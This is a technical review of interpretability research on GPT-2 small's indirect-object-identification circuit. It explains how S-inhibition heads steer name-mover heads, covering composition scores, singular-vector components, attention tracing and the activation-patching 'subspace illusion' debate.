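Kissane and colleagues also examined what the position signal matches in the name movers' keys, along one route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. They multiplied the layer 5 features by the OV matrix of 8.6 and the QK matrix of 9.9, and checked which features of the second name the result would match. Two features accounted for most of the match, and both appear to be active on names that follow "and".

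When the subject came first, the signal raised head 9.9's attention score for the second name, the IO, but when the IO came first, it lowered the score for the second name, S1. Along this route, the name "S-inhibition" therefore fits only the half of the sentences in which the IO comes first. In the rest, the head works partly by promoting the right name. Eight pairs of features explained 62 percent of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, compared with about 15 percent for the entries that involved the autoencoders' errors.

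The model's structure makes this arrangement natural. The second name's residual vector can record that the name follows "and", but the first name's vector can't contain any information about "and" because the word comes later. A signal based on "and" therefore has to act on the second name, and it can favour the first only by reducing attention to the second.

Ge and colleagues report a similar result. When "Mary" came second, the name movers located the name through a feature for an entity that follows "and". When "Mary" came first, they used a feature that GPT-4 described as representing a person or object likely to be the main topic, so the first name also seems to have its own marker. This evidence comes from only two prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous.

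*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) compared many more sentences. Its method improves on Franco and Crovella's single-run trace by measuring contributions by their effect on attention after the softmax, so it can also count a head that works by lowering a competing token's score. The researchers traced a circuit for each sentence that the model completed correctly and grouped the circuits by the connections and directions they used. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 templates made no clear difference within the groups.

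The templates differ in the distance from S1 to S2, so this result fits a signal for order better than one for distance. It isn't conclusive, because a distance signal could use the same directions with different strengths.

Franco and colleagues then compared a representative circuit from each group. The signals that reached the query of 9.9 had negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, as one would expect from Kissane and colleagues' change of sign. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature labelled as the second item in a parallel pair, and 8.6 wrote the same feature at END. In the representative sentence with the IO first, the labels referred more vaguely to repeated or parallel structures.

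The texts that most strongly activated the signal from 8.6 to 9.9 were mostly code and formulas, such as a 2 that follows a 1 or a y that follows an x, and few contained "and". The earlier layers may use "and" as a cue at S2, and 8.6 may turn the result into a more general signal for the second of two things. The evidence for this is thin. A language model wrote the labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive and not conclusive, and the most extreme examples of a signal may not be typical of its use.

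None of these signals contains the name the model has to output. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured which features feed the query of name mover 10.0. The S-inhibition heads' features for position and for the subject's name contributed significantly, but their features for the IO name did not. Features for the IO name did reach the query from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which had already copied "Mary" to END. The query of head 10.0 can therefore match "Mary" directly, which the queries of the name movers in layer 9 can't do with the S-inhibition signal alone.

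### Testing the S-inhibition heads directly

Kissane and colleagues' tests changed layers 5 and 6 at S2, one step before the S-inhibition heads. Their autoencoders for layers 7 and 8 reproduced the activations too poorly on this task to decompose the S-inhibition outputs in the same way. Wang and colleagues' templates allow a more direct test. S1 is eight tokens before S2 in both "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When Mary and John got a drink at the store, John decided to give it to", but "John" is the first of the two names in the first prompt and the second in the other.

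An experimenter could patch the S-inhibition outputs at END from the first sentence into the second. The two sentences have the same repeated name and the same distance, and differ only in order. The logit difference should hardly change if the heads send the distance, but should fall to about −0.99, as in the table, if they send the order. Changing "and" to "alongside" in the first sentence would then show how much of the fall depends on that word.

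## Finding the signal in the weight matrices

The experiments so far all involved running GPT-2 small on chosen sentences. But the model's weights are the same for every sentence, so if head 8.6 regularly steers head 9.9, the direction it uses should be visible in the two heads' matrices. Merullo and colleagues looked for this direction by multiplying the matrices together. Franco and Crovella used the matrices to split the attention scores on individual sentences into parts, then traced each part to the heads that wrote it.

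### A score for pairs of heads

When an S-inhibition head attends to S2, it adds roughly x_S2 · W_OV to the residual stream at END, where W_OV is its OV matrix. Putting this in place of d in the formula for the score gap gives

x_S2 · W_OV · W_QK · (x_IO − x_S1) / 8

Here W_OV belongs to the S-inhibition head and W_QK to the name mover. If their product were zero, the S-inhibition head could not directly change where the name mover attends, whatever the sentence. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures how large the product is:

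composition score = ‖W_OV · W_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ · ‖W_QK‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The division keeps a head from scoring high just because its weights are large, and it keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the directions one head writes were unrelated to those the other reads, the score would be about 0.036, or 1/√768.

The score had worked on toy models. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy to use, because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

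### Splitting a head into components

To fix this, they scored the parts of a head separately, using the singular value decomposition to split its matrix into a sum of components. Component i of an OV matrix reads its input by taking the dot product with a unit vector u_i, multiplies the result by a number s_i, called the singular value, and writes along another unit vector v_i. The vectors u_i are all at right angles to one another, as are the vectors v_i. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 components because it passes its input through only 64 dimensions. The components are numbered from zero in decreasing order of singular value, so 8.6.2 is the component of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

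The composition score of a single component with a name mover is

‖v_i · W_QK‖ / ‖W_QK‖

The singular value cancels, so the score measures how well the component's output direction matches what the name mover reads, not how strongly the head writes in that direction.

The same algebra explains the noise in the scores of whole heads. Because the vectors u_i are at right angles to each other, a head's squared score is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, of which 63 score 0.036 and one scores 0.18. The whole head then scores only 0.042, and ordinary variation between heads could easily hide the difference from 0.036.

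When Merullo and colleagues scored each component of head 8.6 separately against name-mover head 9.9, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average. The largest of 64 normally distributed values is usually only two to three standard deviations above the mean. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. The decomposition worked for value composition too. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out when scored against the S-inhibition component 7.9.6, and on long sequences of random tokens, these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

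The method did not work for key composition, as no component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This is likely because an induction head has to match the current token's identity with one that the previous-token head has copied, and the identities of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens don't fit into one or two directions.

If that is right, the method is best at finding signals that take only a few values. The position signal in IOI has two values, first and second. The token signal has a different value for every name, so a search for one dominant component could miss it even when the same head sends both signals.

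### Deleting and scaling single components

A component with a high score could affect a name mover. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues defined the inhibition score as head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. The inhibition score is 1 if all attention goes to IO, 0 if the two names get equal attention, and −1 if all attention goes to S1. They then set one singular value in an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's weights from the remaining components, and ran the edited model on IOI sentences.

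Deleting the top-scoring component of a head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent. The exception was head 7.3, where the deletion had no strong effect on its own, consistent with the knockout table. The usual drops are substantial for one component out of 64, because several heads contribute to the inhibition and removing even a whole head has a limited effect. In the invented example with four equal heads, removing one head changes the split between the names from 88–12 to 82–18, which lowers the inhibition score from 0.76 to 0.64, or by about 17 percent.

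In another test, the researchers kept one of the 64 components in each S-inhibition head and deleted the rest. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept each head's dominant component, and to 0.04 when they kept component 0, which has the largest singular value. Simplifying these heads by keeping their largest components would therefore delete most of the inhibition. The drop to 0.3 shows that the dominant components don't carry all of the inhibition, and the token signal may account for part of the rest.

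Head 8.10 provides the clearest evidence about what such a component carries. A single component can only write multiples of one vector. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of 8.10 with chosen multiples of the vector for component 8.10.1 and measured head 9.9's attention on 200 sentences, half with the IO name first and half with the subject first.

Scaling the vector down raised the inhibition score when the subject came first and lowered it when the IO came first, so in both cases 9.9 shifted attention away from the first name. Scaling it up shifted attention away from the second name. Which sign goes with which name is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of both vectors of a component leaves the component unchanged. Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect.

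The replacement bypasses 8.10's attention, so the head can't pass anything it would have read from the sentence to 9.9. The name mover still avoids the first or the second name depending on the multiple, regardless of which name is repeated. The model also makes this distinction in unaltered sentences, where the outputs of these components fall on one side of zero when the first name is repeated and on the other side when the second is. This agrees with the partly opposite signals that Franco and colleagues found entering head 9.9 for the two name orders.

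Adding a vector at either name earlier in the model, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The vector was built from the two components of head 3.0.

Interventions of this kind can mislead by activating a route the model doesn't normally use, a problem researchers call the subspace illusion. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the channel's contents between matched sentences, which lowered the logit difference by 97.5 percent.

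### Searching without running the model

If the dominant components are visible in the weights, it might be possible to find a circuit without running the model. Merullo and colleagues tried this by scoring component 7.9.6 against the heads before and after it. Many heads from the published IOI circuit stood out, and more clearly than they did with whole matrices.

The search relied on prior knowledge, however. They started from 7.9.6 because they already knew 7.9 was an S-inhibition head, and they judged by eye whether the known heads stood out.

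The results are less encouraging when the search starts from the name mover, head 9.9. Among the best components of each head before layer 9, component 8.3.0 scored highest against 9.9, but it does not belong to an S-inhibition head. Components 6.1.1, 6.2.5 and 6.7.3 also scored high. Deleting 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, whereas a drop of 7 to 14 percent from 0.7 is about 0.05 to 0.10.

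Head 8.3 seems to have a different function. It attends to words that would make a plausible continuation. Given "I saw the book. I am reading the", for example, it attends to "book". Across 84 pairs of sentences, nouns that suited the verb received about 35 percent of its attention and unsuitable nouns about 5 percent. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0 to the residual stream increased 9.9's average attention to the word 8.3 had picked out, from 9 to 12 percent, though not consistently. The head may help 9.9 find a relevant word to copy, which would explain the high composition score and the lack of an effect on IOI.

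The composition score can't separate the two cases because it leaves out x_S2, the residual vector that the S-inhibition head reads, which appears in the formula at the start of this section. A component can match the name mover's input perfectly and still write almost nothing on IOI sentences if the residual vector at the token it attends to has almost no projection onto u_i.

### Taking apart the score on one sentence

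Franco and Crovella ran the model on a sentence, picked a head that put more than half of its attention on one token, and decomposed that head's QK matrix. This is the matrix of the head that reads the signal, whereas Merullo and colleagues decomposed the matrix of the head that writes it.

Each component of a QK matrix has a query-side vector a_k, a key-side vector b_k and a singular value σ_k. Before the division by 8, the score that a name mover gives to token j is a sum of 64 terms:

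score(j) = Σ (x_END · a_k) · σ_k · (b_k · x_j)

Franco and Crovella appended a 1 to every residual vector and added a row and a column to the matrix to include GPT-2's query and key biases, b_Q and b_K. A term is large only if the vector at END has a large component along a_k and the vector at token j has a large component along b_k. For a given sentence, a few terms are usually large and positive, and the others are small or cancel out.

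The rule for separating signal from noise treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. Suppose the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to a score of 14. The four smallest terms add up to −1, and including the 6 would make the sum positive, so those four are noise. The signal is 9 and 6, which add up to 15, close to the full score.

The signal usually contained 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Head 8.6 used about the same six terms across sentences, and previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, as one would expect of a head that compares token identities, which lends some support to the explanation for the key-composition failure. Attention scores on unrelated text also depended on few terms, so the pattern wasn't specific to IOI.

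To find which earlier heads wrote the signal, Franco and Crovella took each head's output at END, measured how much of it lay along each a_k in the signal, multiplied each measurement by the square root of σ_k, and added the results. The square root divides the singular value evenly between the query side and the key side. They kept the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 70 percent of the total. If one of these heads put more than half of its attention on one token, they repeated the procedure from that head. They did the same on the key side, using b_k and the outputs at the attended token.

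With all 64 terms included, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. After the noise terms were dropped, most of the middle-layer heads no longer appeared to contribute, and S-inhibition head 8.6 became prominent for both name movers.

### Testing the traced links

To check that the links matter, Franco and Crovella took the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the signal directions and either subtracted it (ablation) or added a second copy (boosting). They made these changes either locally, at the input of one later head, or globally, in the earlier head's output, where they could affect every later head. As a control, they used the same number of directions chosen at random from outside the signal.

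For almost all the links tested, ablation lowered the logit difference and boosting raised it. The main exception was the local links into head 9.6, where ablation raised the score of the IO name. Links with larger contributions generally had larger effects. The boosting results are more convincing than the ablation results, since many kinds of damage would lower a model's performance but few would improve it. The local interventions also changed the residual vector only slightly, usually keeping its cosine similarity with the original above 0.999 and typically changing its length by less than 1 percent.

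The comparison with the published circuit used only the links that appeared in more than 170 of the 256 sentences. These links connected 21 heads, 11 of which belonged to the circuit, for a precision of 0.52. The trace starts at the three name movers and works backwards, so it can't reach the backup and negative name movers, and only 16 of the 26 published heads could appear. Finding 11 of those 16 gives a recall of 0.69.

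Recall and precision are both slightly inflated if the 11 heads include the three name movers, because the trace was set to start from them. Without those three, the trace found 8 of the circuit's 13 other heads, a recall of 0.62, and 8 of the 18 heads it found were in the circuit, a precision of 0.44.

Low precision could mean that the trace includes irrelevant heads or that the published circuit lacks relevant ones. Some evidence supports each explanation. Head 2.8, which is not in the circuit, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, and ablating its links affected the model's performance. But a later version of the method gave much smaller traces, which suggests that the earlier ones included some irrelevant heads.

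### Counting the competing tokens

The 2024 trace gives no credit to a head that works by lowering the score of S1, as 8.10 may do. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, brought the other tokens into the calculation. They looked for the smallest set of components, and the smallest subspace, such that the attention would not have occurred if those components had not written there. Their poster for the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines a quantity called relative attention for this purpose:

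relative attention(s) = score(s) − average score of the other tokens

This quantity is linear in the scores, so it can still be split into separate contributions. It is also positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. A token gets more than an equal share only when its e^score exceeds the average of e^score over all tokens. That average is at least e^(average score), so the token's score must be above the average score.

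The converse doesn't hold, and relative attention still understates the effect of suppression. If a signal raises IO's score by 0.5 and lowers S1's by 1.5 in the 14-token example sentence, the first change raises the relative attention on IO by 0.5, while the second raises it by only 1.5/13, or about 0.12. But the second change accounts for three quarters of the increase in the gap between the two names' scores. Relative attention averages over the 13 other tokens, so S1 ("John") counts as just one of them, although in practice it may be the only competitor that matters.

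ACC++, a 2026 method from Franco and colleagues, uses the attention weights themselves. It treats each earlier component's output along each singular direction as a separate candidate and ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then removes them in that order, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average trace from 205 nodes and 639 links to 85 nodes and 154 links. Most links used only one singular direction.

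Franco and colleagues conclude that many of the components in the earlier traces were spurious. The smaller traces still depend on the threshold, which the researchers choose by a rule of thumb. The procedure stops once a few strong contributors have brought the attention below that threshold, so it could miss a weak but genuine contributor such as head 7.3.

### Why singular vectors might match the model's signals

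Both approaches assume that a singular vector corresponds to something the model uses, which isn't obvious. The decomposition forces its vectors to be at right angles even if the model's features aren't. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition also isn't unique, because any rotation of the two vectors in their plane is equally valid.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this alignment in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained an attention head to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. Those features had also become orthogonal to all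 the others, which reduces interference. In a larger version with 20 feature pairs, every pair lined up with singular vectors.

They also proved a result for a single pair. If x is the query-side feature and Σ is the sum of the outer products of all the query-side features with themselves, the trained matrix has one component, whose query-side vector is proportional to

Σ⁻¹ x

and the key side works in the same way. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the alignment is exact. Otherwise the vector tilts away from directions that other features share. Real features are not evenly spread, but with an unevenness close to the highest that they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy model was still above 0.75.

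Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so the researchers tested indirectly whether the singular vectors line up with them. If they do, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. This was true for IOI heads in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family. In Pythia the pattern developed during training, and it disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so the effect isn't due to a few dominant directions in the weights.

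The theorem and the toy model are good support for decomposing QK matrices. But they concern only what makes a head attend, so they are weaker support for the analysis of 8.6.2 and 8.10.1, which are components of OV matrices. The best evidence for those components is still that deleting and scaling them changes 9.9's attention as expected.

### What each method needs and what it misses

The composition score can be computed without sentences or counterfactual prompts, and it covers links that a particular set of sentences might never activate. In practice, it needs a good starting point. Without one, the best match for head 9.9 is head 8.3, and it takes experiments on real text to learn that 8.3 has little to do with IOI. The score also misses signals spread over many directions, and it measures only the direct route between two heads.

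Tracing runs the model once per sentence and finds which links were active in that run. It can also follow the key side, where Merullo and colleagues' search for a dominant component was unsuccessful. But it depends on several cutoffs, such as 50 percent for attention and 70 percent for contributions, and it can't show what a head would do on other sentences. It also misses backup heads that do nothing in the intact model. No version of it traces a signal back through an MLP to the heads that fed it, so part of the route from layer 7 to layer 9 is missing here too.

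The results for head 8.10 show why it helps to use both methods. Franco and Crovella's trace doesn't include the head, but Merullo and colleagues got their clearest control over which name 9.9 avoids by using one of its components. A useful further check would be to measure how much of each output direction, 8.6.2's and 8.10.1's, lies along the query-side vectors that 9.9 uses on IOI sentences. A large overlap would mean that the two methods had found the same channel, one through 9.9's queries and the other through the outputs of the earlier heads.

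Many newer models rule out the composition score for queries and keys in its simple form. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream once, before the first layer, so each head has a single QK matrix. Models with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, instead rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Leaving out any constant vectors, the score before scaling becomes

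x_END · W_Q · R(n) · W_Kᵀ · x_j

where R(n) is a rotation that depends on the distance n between the two tokens. There is now a different QK matrix for every distance, and no single product W_OV · W_QK to measure.

Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring a head's output against W_Q and W_K separately, but did not try it. Since a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, the score with W_Q would be the same at every position. It would show how much of a signal enters the query, but not whether any key responds to it.

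In ACC++, Franco and colleagues move the rotation out of the matrix and into the token vectors. They prove that, under mild conditions, altering each token's vector suitably gives the correct attention score with one fixed QK matrix. This works for tracing because the position of every token in a sentence is known. It doesn't restore a score that depends on the weights alone, since the altered vectors change with position. The alternative is to compute a separate composition score for each distance. In the example sentence, IO is 12 tokens before END and S1 is 10 tokens before it, so even comparing the two names would use two different QK matrices.

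## Checking that a direction really carries the signal

Merullo and colleagues swapped the contents of their channel to guard against the subspace illusion, in which a patch changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, explains how this can happen.

### How a patch can create its own pathway

To patch along a direction v of length 1, an experimenter runs the model on sentences A and B and measures how far each activation vector extends along v. If these projections are p_A and p_B, the patched vector for sentence B is

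act_B + (p_A − p_B) · v

The patch can change the answer only if p_A and p_B differ and later components respond to changes along v. A direction that carries the signal meets both conditions, but a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated parts. Suppose the sentences differ along u, but changes along u don't affect any later component (u is causally disconnected). Changes along w would affect later components, but the value along w is the same in every sentence (w is dormant). Let u and w be perpendicular unit vectors, and let v = (u + w)/√2.

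If A and B differ by Δ along u, they differ by Δ/√2 along v, so the patch adds

(Δ/√2) · v = (Δ/2) · u + (Δ/2) · w

Only the second term, along w, affects later components, and it is absent from ordinary runs. Patching along u alone would have no effect because no later component reads u, nor would patching along w alone, because the sentences don't differ along w. A mix at angle α adds Δ · cos α · sin α along w, so an equal mix, at 45 degrees, has the largest effect.

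Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the equal mix of the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit instead gives (1, 0, 5), which also outputs 5, so we can't tell from the output which direction the network uses.

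### Two measures of success

The fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD, is

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

averaged over pairs of sentences. It is 0 percent if the patch changes nothing, 100 percent if it removes the preference for the IO name, and higher if it reverses the preference. A negative value means that the patch strengthened the preference. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model's top prediction is the subject's name.

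FLDD can be high while interchange accuracy is low because only FLDD counts shifts too small to change the answer. The mean logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the IO name. An FLDD of 50 percent leaves odds of about 5 to 1, so few answers change. Even an FLDD of 100 percent only reduces the mean logit difference to zero, so neither name is favored on average.

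A third word can also get the highest score. As an invented example, suppose the scores are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 4 for "the". A patch that moves both names to 3.5 has an FLDD of 100 percent, but the model now predicts "the", which counts as a failure.

### The IOI experiments

Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". "John" is the repeated name in both, so only the position signal differs. They patched at END to make the model answer "John", and compared three directions:

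- **The MLP direction** lies in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP. The researchers found it by distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch changes the model's answer as intended.
- **The residual direction** lies in the residual stream after layer 8. They found it by DAS too.
- **The gradient direction** lies in the same place, but they did not fit it to the model's answers. It is the direction that most changes the gap between a name mover's scores for the first and second names, averaged over sentences and over the three name movers.

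All three locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. But Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, so a successful direction there would be suspicious. DAS trained on two templates, and the tests used a third with new names, objects and places.

The researchers then split each direction into a part that later components can read (the rowspace part) and a part they can't (the nullspace part). This split is exact for the MLP, because its output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the rest of the model. The residual stream has no such dimensions, because the later heads together read all of it. The researchers therefore defined its rowspace as the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries read, and its nullspace as the other 576.

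| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| – rowspace part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
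| – nullspace part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The MLP direction fails the test because it loses most of its effect when its nullspace part is removed, even though that part has no effect by itself. The derivation predicts this for a mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The two parts are nearly equal in length (0.65 and 0.75). The MLP's output along the gradient direction hardly depended on the order of the names before the patch, but depended strongly on it afterwards.

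The residual and gradient directions pass this check because both keep nearly all of their effect without the nullspace part. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the residual direction for the two name orders.

Wang and colleagues' results provide a rough check on the size of these effects. When they inverted the position signal in the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. That is an FLDD of about 128 percent, close to the 123.6 percent from patching the whole residual stream. The 140.7 percent for the residual direction is harder to explain. Patching the whole stream also patches this direction, so changes in the other 767 dimensions must on balance reduce the effect. DAS searches for the direction with the largest effect, and the one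 it found may include a component that the model doesn't normally use.

Two further experiments support the diagnosis for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction DAS found had an even stronger effect than the original one, so such a direction can exist whatever the layer has learned. They also tested 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, the FLDD was 62 percent, but it fell to 17 percent when they patched the nullspace and rowspace parts as separate dimensions. In the residual stream, the same change barely affected the FLDD (190 and 200 percent).

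They expect directions like this in most MLPs that lie between two communicating heads, because the MLP's input contains the signal and its hidden activations usually preserve the distinction, including in the nullspace. The MLP's output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update at END must pass through.

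### The figures for directions taken from weights

The 97.5 percent drop that Merullo and colleagues reported for their weight-based channel is an FLDD, and the channel's interchange accuracy was 35 percent. In their comparison, a vector optimized by gradient had an FLDD of 111.5 percent and an interchange accuracy of 45.1 percent, while the baseline had −8 and 0 percent.

The baseline patches the whole layer 8 MLP, a component that apparently doesn't carry the signal. It doesn't test a random direction or a patch in the same place. The 111.5 percent is the result for the gradient direction, an average of attention gradients. The direction that DAS optimized in the residual stream reached 140.7 and 74.8 percent, so the weight-based channel is further from the best result than the comparison suggests.

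Patching the whole residual stream, which gives 123.6 and 54.8 percent, is a fairer standard. The channel still does well by comparison, although the two papers used different sentences. The weight-based directions also have the advantage that Merullo and colleagues chose them without optimizing for the model's answers, so the search could not have selected a dormant pathway for its effect on those answers.

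### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger helped develop DAS, and is also a co-author of the conference version of the paper that the reply disputes.)

The first objection is that the nullspace test rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third unit carries the signal, but part of its direction lies in the nullspace of the output weights (0, 2, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

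That figure holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling increases the loss, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Their objection still has some force, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. A network with a single output has only one direction in its rowspace, so the test can't tell good directions from illusory ones in the example meant to explain it. The MLP's rowspace has 768 dimensions, so the test could distinguish between directions there.

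They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a nullspace part. Makelov and colleagues concede something similar about the toy network, where rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction act as the third unit, but they reply that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components. They also admit that the MLP could contain two subspaces that carry the signal and cancel each other out, but consider this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights.

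The other objection is that the effect is too small. Wu and colleagues consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2 percent a failure to find any structure, because the model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. They add that FLDD can be large even when a patch barely changes the model's output. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the IO name from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a choice between two names, the FLDD is about 50 percent.

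This is true of the measure, but the IOI sentences start far from an even split, and an FLDD of 46.7 percent lowers their odds from about 27 to 1 down to 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also note that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so one component shouldn't be expected to change the answer alone. Still, someone who looked only at interchange accuracy probably wouldn't have claimed that the MLP direction carries the signal.

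The two sides largely agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8, 48 percent in that layer's attention output, and 4 percent in the MLP. Within layer 8, leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 lowered accuracy the most, but neither head was enough alone, and the two together stayed below 20 percent. The two sides still disagree about whether a direction that works only under patching is a discovery about the model or a product of the method. For a claim about how GPT-2 ordinarily chooses "Mary", such a direction seems to be a product of the method.

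### Later work on unnatural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the dormant pathway as one case of a wider problem, which is that many interventions produce activations the model never has on real inputs. They call this divergence harmless if it does not affect later computation and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, though they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made.

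An unnatural activation is not enough reason to reject a patch. In the toy network, inputs only produce hidden activations of the form (x, 0, x), so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) occurs naturally. But (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in a unit that the output ignores, whereas (3, 2, 1) gets its effect from a unit that is normally zero.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can distinguish the cases. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew exactly which patches relied on the pathways. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

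DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, they produced most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of successful patches. Two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying these patches on that task.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. When the wrong mechanism pushed neurons out of range, patches that succeeded through it lost more of their effect than genuine successes 82 to 100 percent of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range, this fell to between 39 and 70 percent in the larger models (chance is 50 percent).

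In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring about patches in the residual stream, where Liu and Chen made theirs, but it doesn't show that the MLP direction really carries the signal. Patching the MLP direction makes the MLP write a vector much like the residual direction, which the name movers read in the usual way. No later neuron has to leave its normal range, so the test would probably not flag this patch.

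### What a query-steering direction should pass

For a claim that a direction carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads to a name mover's query, the evidence suggests these checks:

1. In unaltered sentences, the projection at END should differ between the two name orders, and the S-inhibition heads should write most of the difference. The residual direction passes.
2. Patching the whole component should shift the answer the same way. The layer 8 MLP fails here, with its FLDD of −8 percent.
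3. The effect should survive when the experimenter removes the part that the name movers' queries can't read and rescales the rest to length 1.
4. The patch should shift the name movers' attention between the names. Holding their queries at the original values should then remove most of the effect on the answer. A direction that acts by another route could pass the other checks and fail this one.
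5. The result should hold for new names and templates. If DAS succeeds equally well in a layer with random weights, its success is poor evidence about what that layer learned.
6. Both FLDD and interchange accuracy should be compared with a patch of the whole activation vector in the same place. A direction that clearly exceeds it, as the residual direction does, needs an explanation for the excess.

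## Prompts in which both names are repeated

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from a repeated name, which gives the right answer as long as only one name is repeated. Wang and colleagues tested prompts that repeat both names by adding a second mention of the IO name, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", but both names occur twice before END. As a control, they put the subject in the middle sentence instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

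| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Subject scores higher than IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The extra mention of IO lowered the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 35 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. The extra mention of the subject did not lower them, so the middle sentence alone doesn't cause the drop.

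When both names are repeated, removing every repeated name leaves none to output. A model that strictly followed this rule should have no preference between the names and be wrong about half the time. But GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" in more than three quarters of cases, so something besides repetition must favour removing "John".

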